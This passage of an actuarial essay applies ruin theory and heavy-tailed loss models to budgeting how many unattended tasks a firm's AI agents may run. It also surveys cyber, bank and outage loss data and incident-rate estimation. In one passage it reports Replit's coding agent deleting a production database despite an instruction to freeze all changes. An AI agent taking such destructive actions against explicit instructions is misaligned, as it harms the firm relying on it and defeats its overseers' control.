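P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows

The chance that either of two losses exceeds a large x is about 2P(X₁ > x). Under the definition, a very large sum therefore almost always comes from one very large loss. The same holds for any fixed number of losses, and mathematicians call this the principle of a single big jump. Power laws and lognormals both have this property. Foss and colleagues describe the heavy-tailed distributions that lack it as "distinctly pathological".

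Suppose two incidents together cost $1 million. If losses are exponential, every split of the total is equally likely, so one incident accounts for at least 90% of it only 20% of the time. If losses are Lomax with α = 1.5, this happens about 96% of the time.

### Why there is no adjustment coefficient

Heavy-tailed losses make the average of e^(rX) infinite for every positive r, because e^(rx) grows faster than the chance of a loss of size x shrinks. The equation for R therefore has no solution, and Lundberg's inequality gives no bound. Raising the contribution rate doesn't help, because each incident still multiplies the danger score by an amount whose average is infinite.

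When damages are heavy-tailed, the adjustment coefficient R does not exist, but a firm might not notice this from its own records. Any finite list of past losses gives a finite average of e^(rX), so the firm can usually calculate an R and get a reassuring bound on the probability of ruin. That bound assumes that no future loss will be larger than the worst one on the list.

### The Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula

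Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982), in *Estimates for the probability of ruin*, supplied the result that takes the place of Lundberg's. For large reserves,

ψ(u) ≈ (1/θ) × P(Y > u), where P(Y > u) = (1/μ) ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > x) dx

The second quantity, the integrated tail, is the probability that a loss exceeds x, integrated over all x above u and divided by the mean loss. The standard textbook, Asmussen and Albrecher's *Ruin probabilities* (2010), has a chapter on heavy tails.

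The formula comes from an exact expression, the Pollaczek–Khinchine sum. Incidents arrive independently of the past, so each time the surplus reaches a new all-time low, the firm faces the same prospects as it did at the start, but with less money. The chance of another new low is therefore always 1/(1 + θ), and the number of new lows averages 1/θ, which is four for a firm with a loading of 0.25.

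Each new low takes the surplus down by some amount Y below the previous one. A loss has to cover the gap between the current surplus and the old low before any of it counts towards Y. The gap can be of any size, so the chance that Y exceeds y adds up the chances of losses larger than y plus every possible gap. This is how the integrated tail gets in. Ruin occurs if the drops add up to more than the reserve:

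ψ(u) = Σ (θ/(1 + θ)) (1/(1 + θ))ⁿ P(Y₁ + … + Yₙ > u), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

This is true for both light and heavy tails. If Y is subexponential, the single-big-jump principle lets us replace P(Y₁ + … + Yₙ > u) with n × P(Y > u). Averaging over n gives the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula, which is the mean number of new lows, 1/θ, times P(Y > u). Foss and colleagues also prove the converse, that the formula holds only if the integrated tail is subexponential.

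For Lomax losses the integrated tail is

P(Y > u) = (κ/(u + κ))^(α−1)

As the reserve grows, the probability of ruin falls with an exponent of α − 1, one lower than the exponent for a single loss, because the firm has to survive every future incident. At α = 1.5, the probability falls only as the inverse square root of the reserve.

### The budgets

At 40,000 tasks a year the loading is 0.25, so a 1% probability of ruin requires P(Y > u) = 0.0025. The required reserve is therefore u = κ(400^(1/(α−1)) − 1). When α = 2.5, 400^(1/(α−1)) is 54.3 and the reserve is $1.6 million. When α = 1.5, it is 160,000 and the reserve is $1.6 billion.

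To find the budget for a fixed reserve, we solve for the loading θ instead, which must equal P(Y > u)/ε. The budget is then the break-even volume of 50,000 tasks divided by 1 + θ. With a $500,000 reserve and α = 2.5, P(Y > u) is 1.35%, so θ must be 1.35. With α = 1.5, P(Y > u) is 14%, so θ must be 14.

| Losses, all with a $20,000 mean | Reserve needed for 40,000 tasks a year | Tasks a year on a $500,000 reserve |
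|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $0.44 million | 40,800 |
| Lomax, α = 2.5 | $1.6 million | 21,300 |
| Lomax, α = 2 | $8.0 million | 10,300 |
| Lomax, α = 1.5 | $1.6 billion | 3,300 |

The last row describes a firm that has one incident every three years, expects to lose $6,700 a year and pays in $100,000. That is about 15 times its expected annual loss, but the firm still has a 1% chance of ruin.

Better mathematics can't raise these budgets by much. The sum of several drops is at least as large as the largest of them, and Foss and colleagues use this to prove that ψ(u) is at least P(Y > u)/(θ + P(Y > u)) for every reserve u. This bound limits the budget to at most about 21,400 tasks when α = 2.5 and 3,400 when α = 1.5.

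### How wrong is the approximation?

The formula is exact only in the limit of very large reserves, and $500,000 is just 25 average losses. Ramsay and Usabel (1997), in *Calculating Ruin Probabilities via Product Integration*, published accurate values for a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2. Scaled to a $20,000 mean loss, some of their values compare with the formula as follows:

| Reserve | Loading θ | Formula | Accurate value |
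|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.25 | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| $2 million | 0.25 | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| $10 million | 0.25 | 0.80% | 0.87% |
| $2 million | 0.10 | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| $2 million | 1.00 | 0.99% | 1.06% |

The formula underestimates the probability of ruin in every row, and the error is largest when the loading is small. The error can also be much larger than these rows show. *Comparison of Ruin Probability Estimates in the Presence of Heavy Tails* (Konstantinidis, 1999) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of ruin for Pareto losses with a tail index of 3.01. With a reserve of 100 average losses and a loading of 1%, the formula gives a probability of 0.14%, while the true figure is at least 7%. With a loading of 50%, the formula's result is less than 10% too low.

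The missing probability comes from firms that are worn down by ordinary losses. A firm with a thin loading has many new lows, and enough moderate drops can exhaust a modest reserve even if none of them is huge. *On the transition from heavy traffic to heavy tails* (Olvera-Cravioto, Blanchet and Glynn, 2010) shows where ruin from many moderate losses gives way to ruin from one huge loss, using waiting times in a queue, which obey the same equations as ruin. If losses have finite variance (α above 2) and the loading is thin, the probability of ruin at first falls exponentially as the reserve grows, much as it does for light tails. Past a certain reserve, it follows a power law instead. Setting the paper's two approximations equal for α = 2.5 and θ = 0.25 puts the changeover a little above $1 million, so at 40,000 tasks a year the firm with $500,000 would be on the exponential side.

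The errors can be corrected for this firm. Ramsay (2003), in *A solution to the ruin problem for Pareto distributions*, reduced the exact probability to a single integral that a computer can evaluate directly. For α = 2.5, an integral of this kind gives the following:

- The probability of ruin at 40,000 tasks a year with $1.6 million is about 1.65%, so a 1% tolerance really needs about $2.1 million.
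- At 40,000 tasks with only $500,000, it is about 12%, where the formula gives 5.4% and exponential losses give 0.54%.
- The yearly budget on $500,000 is about 19,300 tasks instead of 21,300.

The budget changes little because the firm reaches its 1% tolerance only with a thick loading, where the formula works well. For α = 1.5, the corrections to the required reserve and the budget are negligible. This is consistent with *Heavy Loads and Heavy Tails* (2023), which shows that for tail indices between 1 and 2, the thin-loading limit has the same power-law tail as the formula, with no exponential decay before it.

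Although the lognormal is described as an intermediate case, it can require a larger reserve than the Pareto. Ramsay and Usabel also tabulated a lognormal distribution in which the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 1.8. With the same $20,000 mean and a loading of 0.25, the firm would need about $10.8 million to keep its probability of ruin at 1%, compared with $8.8 million for the Pareto distribution with α = 2. The lognormal gives the lower probability of ruin only when the reserve exceeds roughly $14 million, which may be far more than the firm could hold. Even if a firm with a $500,000 reserve could prove that its losses were lognormal, it would have about a 37% chance of ruin at 40,000 tasks a year.

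### What doubling the reserve buys

At 40,000 tasks a year, doubling the reserve from $500,000 to $1 million divides the probability of ruin by 148 if losses are exponential. If losses follow a power law, each doubling of an already large reserve divides the probability by only 2^(α−1), which is 2.8 for α = 2.5 and 1.4 for α = 1.5. A firm with exponential losses can make ruin ten times less likely by adding $230,000 to its reserve, while a firm with power-law losses has to multiply its reserve by 4.6 if α = 2.5 and by 100 if α = 1.5.

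At a 1% tolerance, doubling the reserve to $1 million raises the budget by 4,600 tasks a year for exponential losses, about 11,000 for α = 2.5 and only 1,200 for α = 1.5. The increase is smaller for exponential losses than for α = 2.5 because the firm is already close to the break-even volume. It is smallest for α = 1.5 because even $1 million is small compared with the losses that drive the risk of ruin.

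Doubling the yearly contribution, by contrast, doubles the budget under any tail, because the probability of ruin depends on λ and c only through their ratio. With α = 1.5, the budget would rise from 3,300 tasks to 6,700 for another $100,000 a year. Neither purchase looks attractive, and a firm that believed its tail index was 1.5 would do better to change what its agents can damage.

### Ruin without warning

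When losses are light-tailed, a shrinking reserve gives warning of ruin, but heavy tails largely remove this warning. Foss and colleagues show that when a firm that started with a large reserve is ruined, its surplus typically grows at the normal average rate, with only small deviations, until the incident that ruins it.

The firm is therefore usually richer just before ruin than when it started. For the firm running 21,300 tasks a year with α = 2.5, the limiting formula implies that half of all ruins happen when the surplus is above about $810,000. In half of these ruins, the shortfall (the amount by which the final loss exceeds the surplus) is more than about $310,000. For α = 1.5, that figure is $1.5 million. With exponential losses, the average shortfall was only $20,000, which a firm could probably borrow.

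Growth to a surplus of $810,000 is weak evidence that the agents are reliable enough to be given more to do, though a manager might reasonably read it that way. Firms heading for ruin show the same kind of growth as firms that will never be ruined, until the incident that ruins them.

Checking the reserve balance still has some value when the loading is small. At 40,000 tasks a year with α = 2.5, ordinary losses cause much of the damage, so a falling reserve would be worth acting on, although the check would not catch a single large loss.

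### A simpler rule for deadlines

Heavy tails make one calculation easier. Over a fixed period, and for a large enough reserve,

probability of ruin ≈ expected number of incidents × P(X > u)

Only an incident larger than the reserve matters, so the firm estimates its probability of ruin by multiplying the number of incidents by the chance that each is that large. With α = 1.5, one incident in 364 costs more than $500,000. A 1% tolerance therefore allows 3.64 incidents, or 36,400 tasks, before the next review.

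The rule is unreliable if ordinary losses would use up much of the reserve in the meantime. With α = 2.5 it allows 13 incidents, or 131,000 tasks, which is more than the limit of 117,000 tasks for exponential losses over a period without contributions. That can't be right, because the rule ignores the $260,000 that 13 incidents cost on average even if none is unusual. A better version, which Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues use in their proofs, first subtracts the average cost of the other incidents from the reserve. This lowers the limit to about 70,000 tasks, and the chance that two or three large losses combine lowers it somewhat further.

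For longer periods with contributions coming in, Foss and colleagues give a formula that can be read as a sum over time. In year t the surplus has typically grown to u + (c − λμ)t, so the chance of ruin in that year is about λ times the chance of a loss larger than that. Adding up the years until a deadline gives the finite-horizon probability, and adding them up for ever gives the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula again. With α = 1.5, a $500,000 reserve and a 1% tolerance, the budgets are:

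| Years covered by the 1% tolerance | Tasks per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37,700 |
| 5 | 11,200 |
| 10 | 7,800 |
| No deadline | 3,300 |

For exponential losses, the budget with no deadline was a little over a third of the one-year budget. For power-law losses it is less than a tenth, because the risk of ruin persists far longer. At 3,300 tasks a year, a tenth of the firm's lifetime probability of ruin comes from incidents more than 540 years in the future. Restricting an AI agent today because of those incidents makes no sense, so the case for a finite horizon is stronger for heavy tails than for light ones. Renewing a one-year budget every year is still risky, though, and with heavy tails the firm's balance will give little indication that anything is wrong.

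### When the mean is infinite

If α is 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite and ruin is certain at any contribution rate. To see why, suppose every loss above some limit M were reduced to M. The reduced losses have a finite mean, which grows without bound as M rises. For a large enough M, expected reduced losses exceed the contributions, so the reduced losses are certain to ruin the firm eventually. The real losses are at least as large, so they are certain to ruin it too.

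If losses follow a Lomax distribution with α = 1 and κ = $20,000, half of all incidents cost less than $20,000. Yet a firm with one incident and $100,000 in contributions a year is certain to be ruined, even if each loss is capped at $3 million, because the capped losses average slightly over $100,000.

If the firm contributes $1 million a year instead, ruin is still certain in theory, but the argument now depends on losses of about 10²⁶ dollars, far more money than exists. The infinite mean is a property of the formula fitted to the losses, and no real firm can lose an infinite amount. In practice, the expected loss depends almost entirely on the largest possible loss, which a log of past incidents may not show. Premiums, loadings and lifetime budgets are all calculated from the mean, so none of them can be trusted until someone has established that maximum.

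The rule for deadlines still works because it doesn't use the mean. In this example, one incident in 26 costs more than $500,000, so a firm with a reserve of that size has about a 4% chance of ruin in a year when it expects one incident. To keep the chance at 1%, the firm could run about 2,600 tasks before its next review.

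## Which kind of tail do the loss data support?

The available loss data support a heavy tail, but they come from hacked companies, banks and faulty software, and hardly any concern AI agents. Estimates of the tail index run from below 0.5 to above 1. Eventual ruin is certain if the index is 1 or less, so whether any budget is workable depends on which estimate applies.

### No claims record yet

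By early December 2026, no insurer had published a set of closed claims for damage by AI agents. Without one, Xu and colleagues tested their pricing method on a simulated portfolio, the logs of 1,000 coding tasks, and 10,037 incidents from a general security database.

Insurers have probably begun to receive claims for AI losses. In November 2026, Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer, reported that AI was outside the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data, according to a copy of its press release (LiveNews.co.nz, *Allianz*, 2026). Part of the reason is that many AI losses are recorded as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and most insurers have no system for tracking them (Hinton, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, 2026). Allianz is still building a scheme to sort claims by cause.

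Incident reports and lawsuits are easier to find. Romanosky and Robinson, of the research organization RAND, examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits for a report published in September 2026. Hinton (2026) writes in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that 84% of the incidents were deepfakes or misinformation, and 60% of the suits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Neither group includes cases such as an agent deleting its owner's database. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that firms deploying AI "barely register in the data yet". The incidents and lawsuits are also counted without dollar amounts, so nobody can fit a tail to them.

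### Fewer incidents per use, but larger ones

Trout and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure how AI incidents are changing. They built one index of incidents and one of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index combines four series:

- reports in the public AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures on content violations
- Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports
- lawsuits over generative AI

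The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the messages they send to ChatGPT, the tokens that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, with spending given double weight. The incident index grew roughly 100% a year and the usage index roughly 350%. By 2025 they had reached 3.8 and 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of them.

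The direction is probably right for chatbots, but the 80% figure is a poor guide to agents. Most of the usage is by consumers, several series have no figures for 2023, and a banned account may have done no harm. A company that looks harder for violations will also report more of them. The only comparison within a single company is the ratio of OpenAI's content figures to ChatGPT messages, which fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Firms whose agents fail have reason to keep quiet. The calculations come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author and sells AI insurance, so it gains if buyers and other insurers see agents as insurable.

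Simple counts of incidents have grown more slowly than the index. Allianz's report uses figures from an MIT project that recorded 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, an average rise of 59% a year. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) cites the broker WTW's estimate of about 50% annual growth from 2022 to 2024. At these slower rates, the fall per unit of use would be even steeper.

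Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio contains no information about the distribution of losses, which is a serious gap for an autonomy budget. If incidents per task fall by 80% but each costs five times as much, the expected loss per task is the same, yet ruin is more likely because the reserve covers fewer losses of average size.

Their evidence that the largest losses are rising is a list of cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal later made the airline honour it, which cost the airline a few hundred dollars. In 2025, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, claiming that false statements by an AI search feature had lost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect some wrongful-death suits to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Allianz thinks a single case, such as a truck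 crash involving a driver-assistance system, could cost insurers about $100 million.

The largest recorded loss is bound to rise somewhat as incidents become more common. With power-law losses, the largest of n losses typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If α is 1.5, the 3.8-fold increase in the incident index would by itself raise the record about 2.4 times. That is far too little to explain a jump from hundreds of dollars to tens of millions. However, these cases are not a consistent sample. Some of the sums are demands or forecasts, and none of the cases involves an agent damaging its own firm's systems. The cases do suggest that companies now use AI where mistakes cost more. A firm that gives its agents wider permissions should therefore expect its future losses to be larger than its past losses indicate.

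### How to estimate a tail

The Hill estimator, the standard way to estimate a tail index (α), uses only the largest losses. An analyst sorts the losses, chooses how many of the largest to use (k), and takes the next largest as the threshold. The analyst then divides each of the k losses by the threshold and takes the natural logarithm of each result. The estimate of α is 1 divided by the average of these logarithms. This works because, for an exact power law, the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

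Suppose a firm's five largest incident losses were $400,000, $150,000, $100,000, $60,000 and $50,000. With k = 4, the threshold is $50,000, and the ratios of the four larger losses to it are 8, 3, 2 and 1.2. The natural logarithms of these ratios average 1.01, so the estimate of α is the reciprocal, 0.99, which implies an infinite mean. If the largest loss had been $200,000 instead, the estimate would be 1.19, which implies a finite mean.

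The standard error of the estimated tail index α is about α/√k, where k is the number of losses in the tail. An estimate of 1.5 from ten large losses has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.6. Ruin is certain at the low end of that interval, while the high end allows a budget of about 20,000 tasks a year. An analyst needs nearly 100 tail losses to get within 20% of the true α, which means about 1,000 incidents if the tail is the largest tenth of all losses. The firm with $500,000 has 2.5 incidents a year at 25,000 tasks, so it would need 400 years to record that many.

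No rule fixes k in advance. Analysts therefore draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every possible k, and look for a stretch where the curve is flat. The choice matters because most heavy-tailed distributions resemble a power law only far out in the tail. An analyst who includes too many ordinary losses gets the wrong answer however large the sample is. With unlimited data, the Hill estimate would settle at these values:

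| Losses used | Exponential | Lognormal (σ = 1.8) | Lomax, α = 2.5 | Lomax, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Largest 10% | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Largest 1% | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

When half the losses are included, even exponential damage looks like a power law with a very heavy tail. The exponential is clearly distinguishable from the other distributions when only the largest 1% of losses are used, but the lognormal still looks much like the Lomax with α = 1.5. In a record of 1,000 incidents, the largest 1% is only ten losses.

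The peaks-over-threshold method reduces this bias. An analyst keeps the losses above a high threshold, subtracts the threshold from each, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) explains that if the tail is close enough to a power law far out, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow this distribution. For heavy tails, it is the same as the Lomax distribution used for the budgets above. Its second parameter accounts for the curvature that biases the Hill estimate, so with Lomax losses and enough data, the fit gives the right α at any threshold. But the estimate is less precise. If the true α is 1.5, its standard error is about 2.5 times that of the Hill estimate from the same number of losses.

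### Cyber losses in dollars

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) has the largest set of dollar losses. Malavasi and colleagues started with 132,126 cyber events between 2008 and 2020 from Advisen's commercial database. Only 3,792 of these, under 3%, had both a dollar loss and full details of the company. They calculated Hill estimates at a range of thresholds for each type of event and each industry. The typical estimate was below 0.5, so they concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

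That conclusion is too strong, as two categories that resemble agent errors show:

| Type of error | Losses | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuring or implementing IT systems | 57 | $18.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Processing orders, purchases and similar | 39 | $86.4 million | $2.6 million |

A lognormal distribution with the same mean and median as the processing errors has a finite mean, yet the Hill estimate from the largest half of its values is 0.47. Estimates below 0.5 may therefore show only that many of the thresholds were too low.

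The losses still appear to have a heavy tail. The mean is 23 times the median for configuration errors and 33 times for processing errors, compared with 3.4 times for Lomax losses with α = 1.5. But with so few losses, one or two very large ones could account for much of the gap.

Malavasi and colleagues also used the peaks-over-threshold method. For each category, they chose the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the generalized Pareto distribution. For configuration errors, they needed no threshold and kept all 57 losses. This is weak support for the distribution, because a test on so few losses rejects only a very bad fit.

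By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) models losses from cyber complaints to the French national gendarmerie and concludes that the mean is finite. Differences between the samples probably explain some of the disagreement. Advisen collects its cases from news media, regulators and breach notifications, which are likely to miss many of the small losses that victims report to the police.

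Researchers also disagree about whether cyber losses are growing. Malavasi and colleagues found that the mean and median loss had both risen since 2008, but two earlier studies they cite, one by Maillart and Sornette and one by Eling and Wirfs, found declines. If the distribution is changing over time, a tail index fitted to ten years of data may not describe any one of those years.

### Counting victims instead of dollars

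Dollar figures for cyber losses are scarce, so several studies measure how many people or companies an event affected. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, found a similar figure for the number of organizations caught in one event. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and identified more than 150 events with at least two victims each. They report an exponent of 1.74 for the probability density, which is equivalent to a tail index of 0.74. An event ten times as large is therefore about 5.5 times as rare.

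Henderson and colleagues found that a power law passed their goodness-of-fit test. A lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cutoff both fitted slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant. The team kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, had earlier found that a lognormal distribution described the size of US data breaches well. If losses follow a lognormal, their mean is finite, so ruin is not inevitable.

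A tail index for the number of victims has to be converted before it applies to dollars. If cost is proportional to the number of victims raised to a power b, the tail index for cost is the index for victims divided by b. Malavasi and colleagues mention research that found this kind of relationship between lost records and losses. Suppose the index for records is 0.7. If a breach with ten times as many records costs five times as much, b is about 0.7 and the index for dollars is 1.0. If it costs only three times as much, the index is about 1.5. We therefore need to measure how cost grows with breach size before we can use the count data to determine whether the mean cost is finite.

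Henderson and colleagues' index also describes damage across many organizations at once. An insurer that covers all of them needs that figure, but each organization bears only its own loss.

### Banks and software outages

Bank operational losses are closer to agent damage in some ways, because they include failed systems and processing mistakes as well as fraud. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, Moscadelli (2004) fitted peaks-over-threshold models to losses from 89 banks, collected by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors. The estimated tail index ranged from about 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines and was below 1 in six of them.

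In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) show that pooling risks, which normally reduces the capital a bank needs, can increase it when the risks have an infinite mean. They also warn that a mixture of different kinds of loss can distort the estimates. The data are therefore good evidence that errors in large organizations can be very costly, but weaker evidence that the mean loss is infinite.

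Software outages have no comparable record. The best-known case is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which crashed computers around the world. Henderson and colleagues use an estimate of $1.7 billion for the total loss, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. Estimates for even the best-documented outage differ by a factor of ten or more, so nobody can yet estimate the tail reliably.

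### Why pooled data can mislead a single firm

A database that covers many firms can have a heavier tail than any of the firms in it. Suppose damage at every firm is exponential, with a mean proportional to the firm's size, and firm sizes follow a power law with an index of 1.1. The pooled losses then follow a power law with the same index, although no single firm faces a heavy tail. Malavasi and colleagues note that larger companies tend to suffer larger losses. A global bank's losses therefore don't show that a company with 50 employees could lose as much, but it would still be unsafe for that company to assume its tail is exponential.

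Missing reports distort the data further. If people fail to report minor losses but report everything above the threshold, the average loss looks too high, but estimates of α are unaffected. But even among serious incidents, a $10 million loss is more likely to become public than a $1 million one. If each tenfold increase in size doubles the chance of a report, a true α of 1.5 will look like 1.2.

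Insurance payments are biased in the other direction. Henderson and colleagues point out that deductibles and policy limits reduce these payments, so their distribution looks safer than that of the actual damage.

A firm's own records avoid the problem of pooling, but they are usually short, which tends to make the tail look light. If damage follows the Lomax distribution with α = 1.5 and a mean of $20,000, a firm that has had 20 incidents has a 57% chance of having seen none above $100,000 and a 95% chance of having seen none above $500,000. Most firms in this position would wrongly conclude from their records that large losses do not happen to them.

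### Which agent roles have bounded damage?

Because the data cannot determine the tail index, a firm can often learn more by working out what its agents can damage. Every firm's loss is bounded by its total worth, so it is more useful to find out whether a particular role's losses have a limit well below the reserve.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a trial by the software investor Jason Lemkin, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. Lemkin later recovered the data with a rollback. The loss from such a deletion is limited to the cost of rebuilding the data plus the business lost in the meantime, because once the data are gone the agent can delete no more. That limit was small for a trial project, but at PocketOS, whose database held its customers' bookings, the same kind of error could have wiped out most of the company's value.

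That limit depends on what the agent can reach, which may be more than its role requires. PocketOS would have badly underestimated its maximum loss if it had based the estimate on the value of the test environment where its agent was supposed to be working.

Trading has no comparable limit. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital switched on new trading software that its staff had failed to install on one of eight servers. Old code on that server began sending orders and didn't stop. The software was acting unattended, though it was not an AI agent. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. It survived only because outside investors put in $400 million.

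Knight lost about $10 million a minute, though its individual orders were small. The 212 customer orders did not limit the loss, which depended on how fast the software traded, how long it ran and how prices moved. As with duplicate payments, the total was a rate of loss multiplied by an uncertain duration.

The same reasoning gives a rough classification of common roles:

| Role | What limits the cost of one incident | Reasonable assumption |
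|---|---|---|
| Reading internal files, with no way to send data out | The agent changes nothing, so a loss requires someone to act on its mistake | Small in most settings |
| Working on a copy of data | The value of the copy, if no live credentials are within reach | Bounded |
| Changing a production database | The cost of rebuilding the data and the business lost meanwhile | Bounded, perhaps above the reserve |
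| Issuing refunds or payments | The money and credit available in the account | Bounded by that amount |
| Trading or signing contracts | Little, because the obligations can exceed the cash the agent holds | Heavy-tailed |
| Advising customers or making public statements | Whatever a court awards or customers take elsewhere | Heavy-tailed |

In the first row, Xu and colleagues treat a read-only action as incapable of causing a claimable loss, because it changes nothing that would need restoring. That seems right for direct damage. But an agent that can read confidential files and also send messages can disclose them, and an analyst's wrong figure can lead a manager to make an expensive decision. Insurers might attribute that second loss to the manager, but the firm still pays for it.

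A bound on losses helps only if it is low enough for the firm's reserve to cover. If a production database would cost $2 million to rebuild, its damage is technically light-tailed, yet one incident can still exhaust a $500,000 reserve. The firm should then worry about the chance of a total loss, and whether the tail is light or heavy makes little difference.

If a firm cannot name a credible maximum loss for a role, it should assume a heavy tail. An index of 1.5 is a reasonable starting point, and not an especially cautious one, since most published estimates for cyber events and bank losses are lower. The firm would need good evidence from its own systems before assuming 2.5, and a few years without a large loss would not be enough.

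## How well can the rate of damaging incidents be known?

A firm needs about 30,000 consecutive incident-free unattended tasks before it can say with 95% confidence that its agents cause at most one incident per 10,000 tasks. At 25,000 tasks a year, the firm with $500,000 could complete that many in 14 months, so an incident rate is far easier to learn than a tail index. But the rate may change before the firm finishes measuring it, and even modest doubt about the rate cuts the budget sharply.

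### The rule of three

If each task has a chance p of causing an incident and tasks are independent, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Suppose the firm rejects any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot reject satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 = 2.996, and the upper bound is

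p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a rate of one in 10,000, the firm needs 47,400 tasks if it has one incident on record and 63,000 if it has two.

The light-tailed budget allowed 4.08 incidents a year. If the firm uses the upper bound, 3/n, as its incident rate, the budget is 4.08 × n/3 tasks a year, or 1.36 for every clean task so far. A record of 10,000 clean tasks justifies 13,600 tasks a year, and 30,000 clean tasks justify the full 40,800.

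The test is hard to pass. Agents whose true rate is exactly one incident in 10,000 have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without one. To have an even chance, they need a true rate of about one in 43,000. A firm should count each role separately, which means passing the test for each one. It needs 3,000 clean tasks to support a rate of one in 1,000 for migrating databases, and 300,000 to support one in 100,000 for drafting documents. A cautious firm also takes longer to gather this evidence. On the heavy-tailed budget of 3,300 tasks a year, it would need nine years to reach 30,000.

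A "clean" task is one in which nobody has found an incident, though one may have occurred. If the firm discovers half of its incidents, 30,000 apparently clean tasks support a rate of one in 5,000. Some errors also surface late, which is why insurers hold money for losses that have occurred but nobody has reported yet. A firm should leave its most recent tasks out of n until errors in them have had time to appear.

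### Rates too low to test

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in 1993 that testing can't establish the reliability of life-critical software. The target for aircraft control systems was about one failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical.

A rate of one incident in 10,000 tasks is far less demanding than that, and a firm could run 30,000 trial tasks over a weekend to test this rate. The argument applies more strongly to the rare, very large incidents that matter most when damages are heavy-tailed. With a tail index of 1.5, one incident in 364 costs more than $500,000, or one task in 3.64 million at the assumed incident rate. Supporting that figure takes about 11 million tasks without such a loss, or 270 years at 40,000 tasks a year.

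Butler and Finelli also considered the shortcut of building a reliable system from several less reliable ones. If a firm's agents make a damaging error in one task in 100, and an automated checker misses one error in 100, the combined rate is one in 10,000 only if the checker's misses are independent of how hard the error is to see. In that case, a few hundred tests of each part would be enough to show the combined rate. Butler and Finelli objected that tests cannot establish this independence either, because the joint failures that would disprove it are as rare as the incidents being measured.

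### Why a larger reserve cannot make up for an uncertain rate

Suppose the firm believes its rate is one in 10,000 but allows a 10% chance that it is one in 5,000. At 40,800 tasks a year, the higher rate means an expected 8.16 incidents and $163,200 in losses, more than the $100,000 in contributions. Ruin would then be certain eventually, so the firm's lifetime probability of ruin is at least 10%, however large its reserve.

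Adding the risk from the lower rate brings the total probability of ruin to 10.7% with a $500,000 reserve. Doubling the reserve reduces it only to 10.0%. However large the reserve, the probability of ruin cannot fall below the probability that expected losses exceed contributions.

Running fewer tasks does lower the risk. At one incident in 5,000 tasks, the break-even volume is 25,000 tasks. To bring the overall probability of ruin back to 1%, the firm has to cut its volume to about 22,800 tasks, a little over half the budget it had when it was sure of its incident rate.

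The floor applies to ruin at any time, and a firm that has underestimated its rate usually has years to discover the mistake. At the higher rate it loses $63,200 a year on average, so its reserve lasts about eight years. The time-dependent Lundberg inequality bounds its chance of ruin within the first year at 0.1%. Whether the firm survives depends on how quickly it notices the mistake and cuts the work.

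Each incident doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, because an incident is twice as likely at that rate. Each year of work also divides the odds by 59, because 4.08 more incidents are expected at the higher rate and e^4.08 is 59. If the firm has eight incidents a year, the probability it gives the higher rate rises from 10% to 32% after one year, 68% after two and 90% after three.

### Updating the budget from experience

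A real firm has more than two possible rates to consider. The usual way to represent its uncertainty about the rate p is a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to p^(a−1)e^(−bp) and a mean of a/b. The firm can treat this as equivalent to having seen a incidents in b tasks. If it then observes k incidents in n tasks, the Poisson probability of that record is proportional to p^k e^(−np). Multiplying the density by this probability gives another gamma distribution, so the firm can update by adding k to a and n to b.

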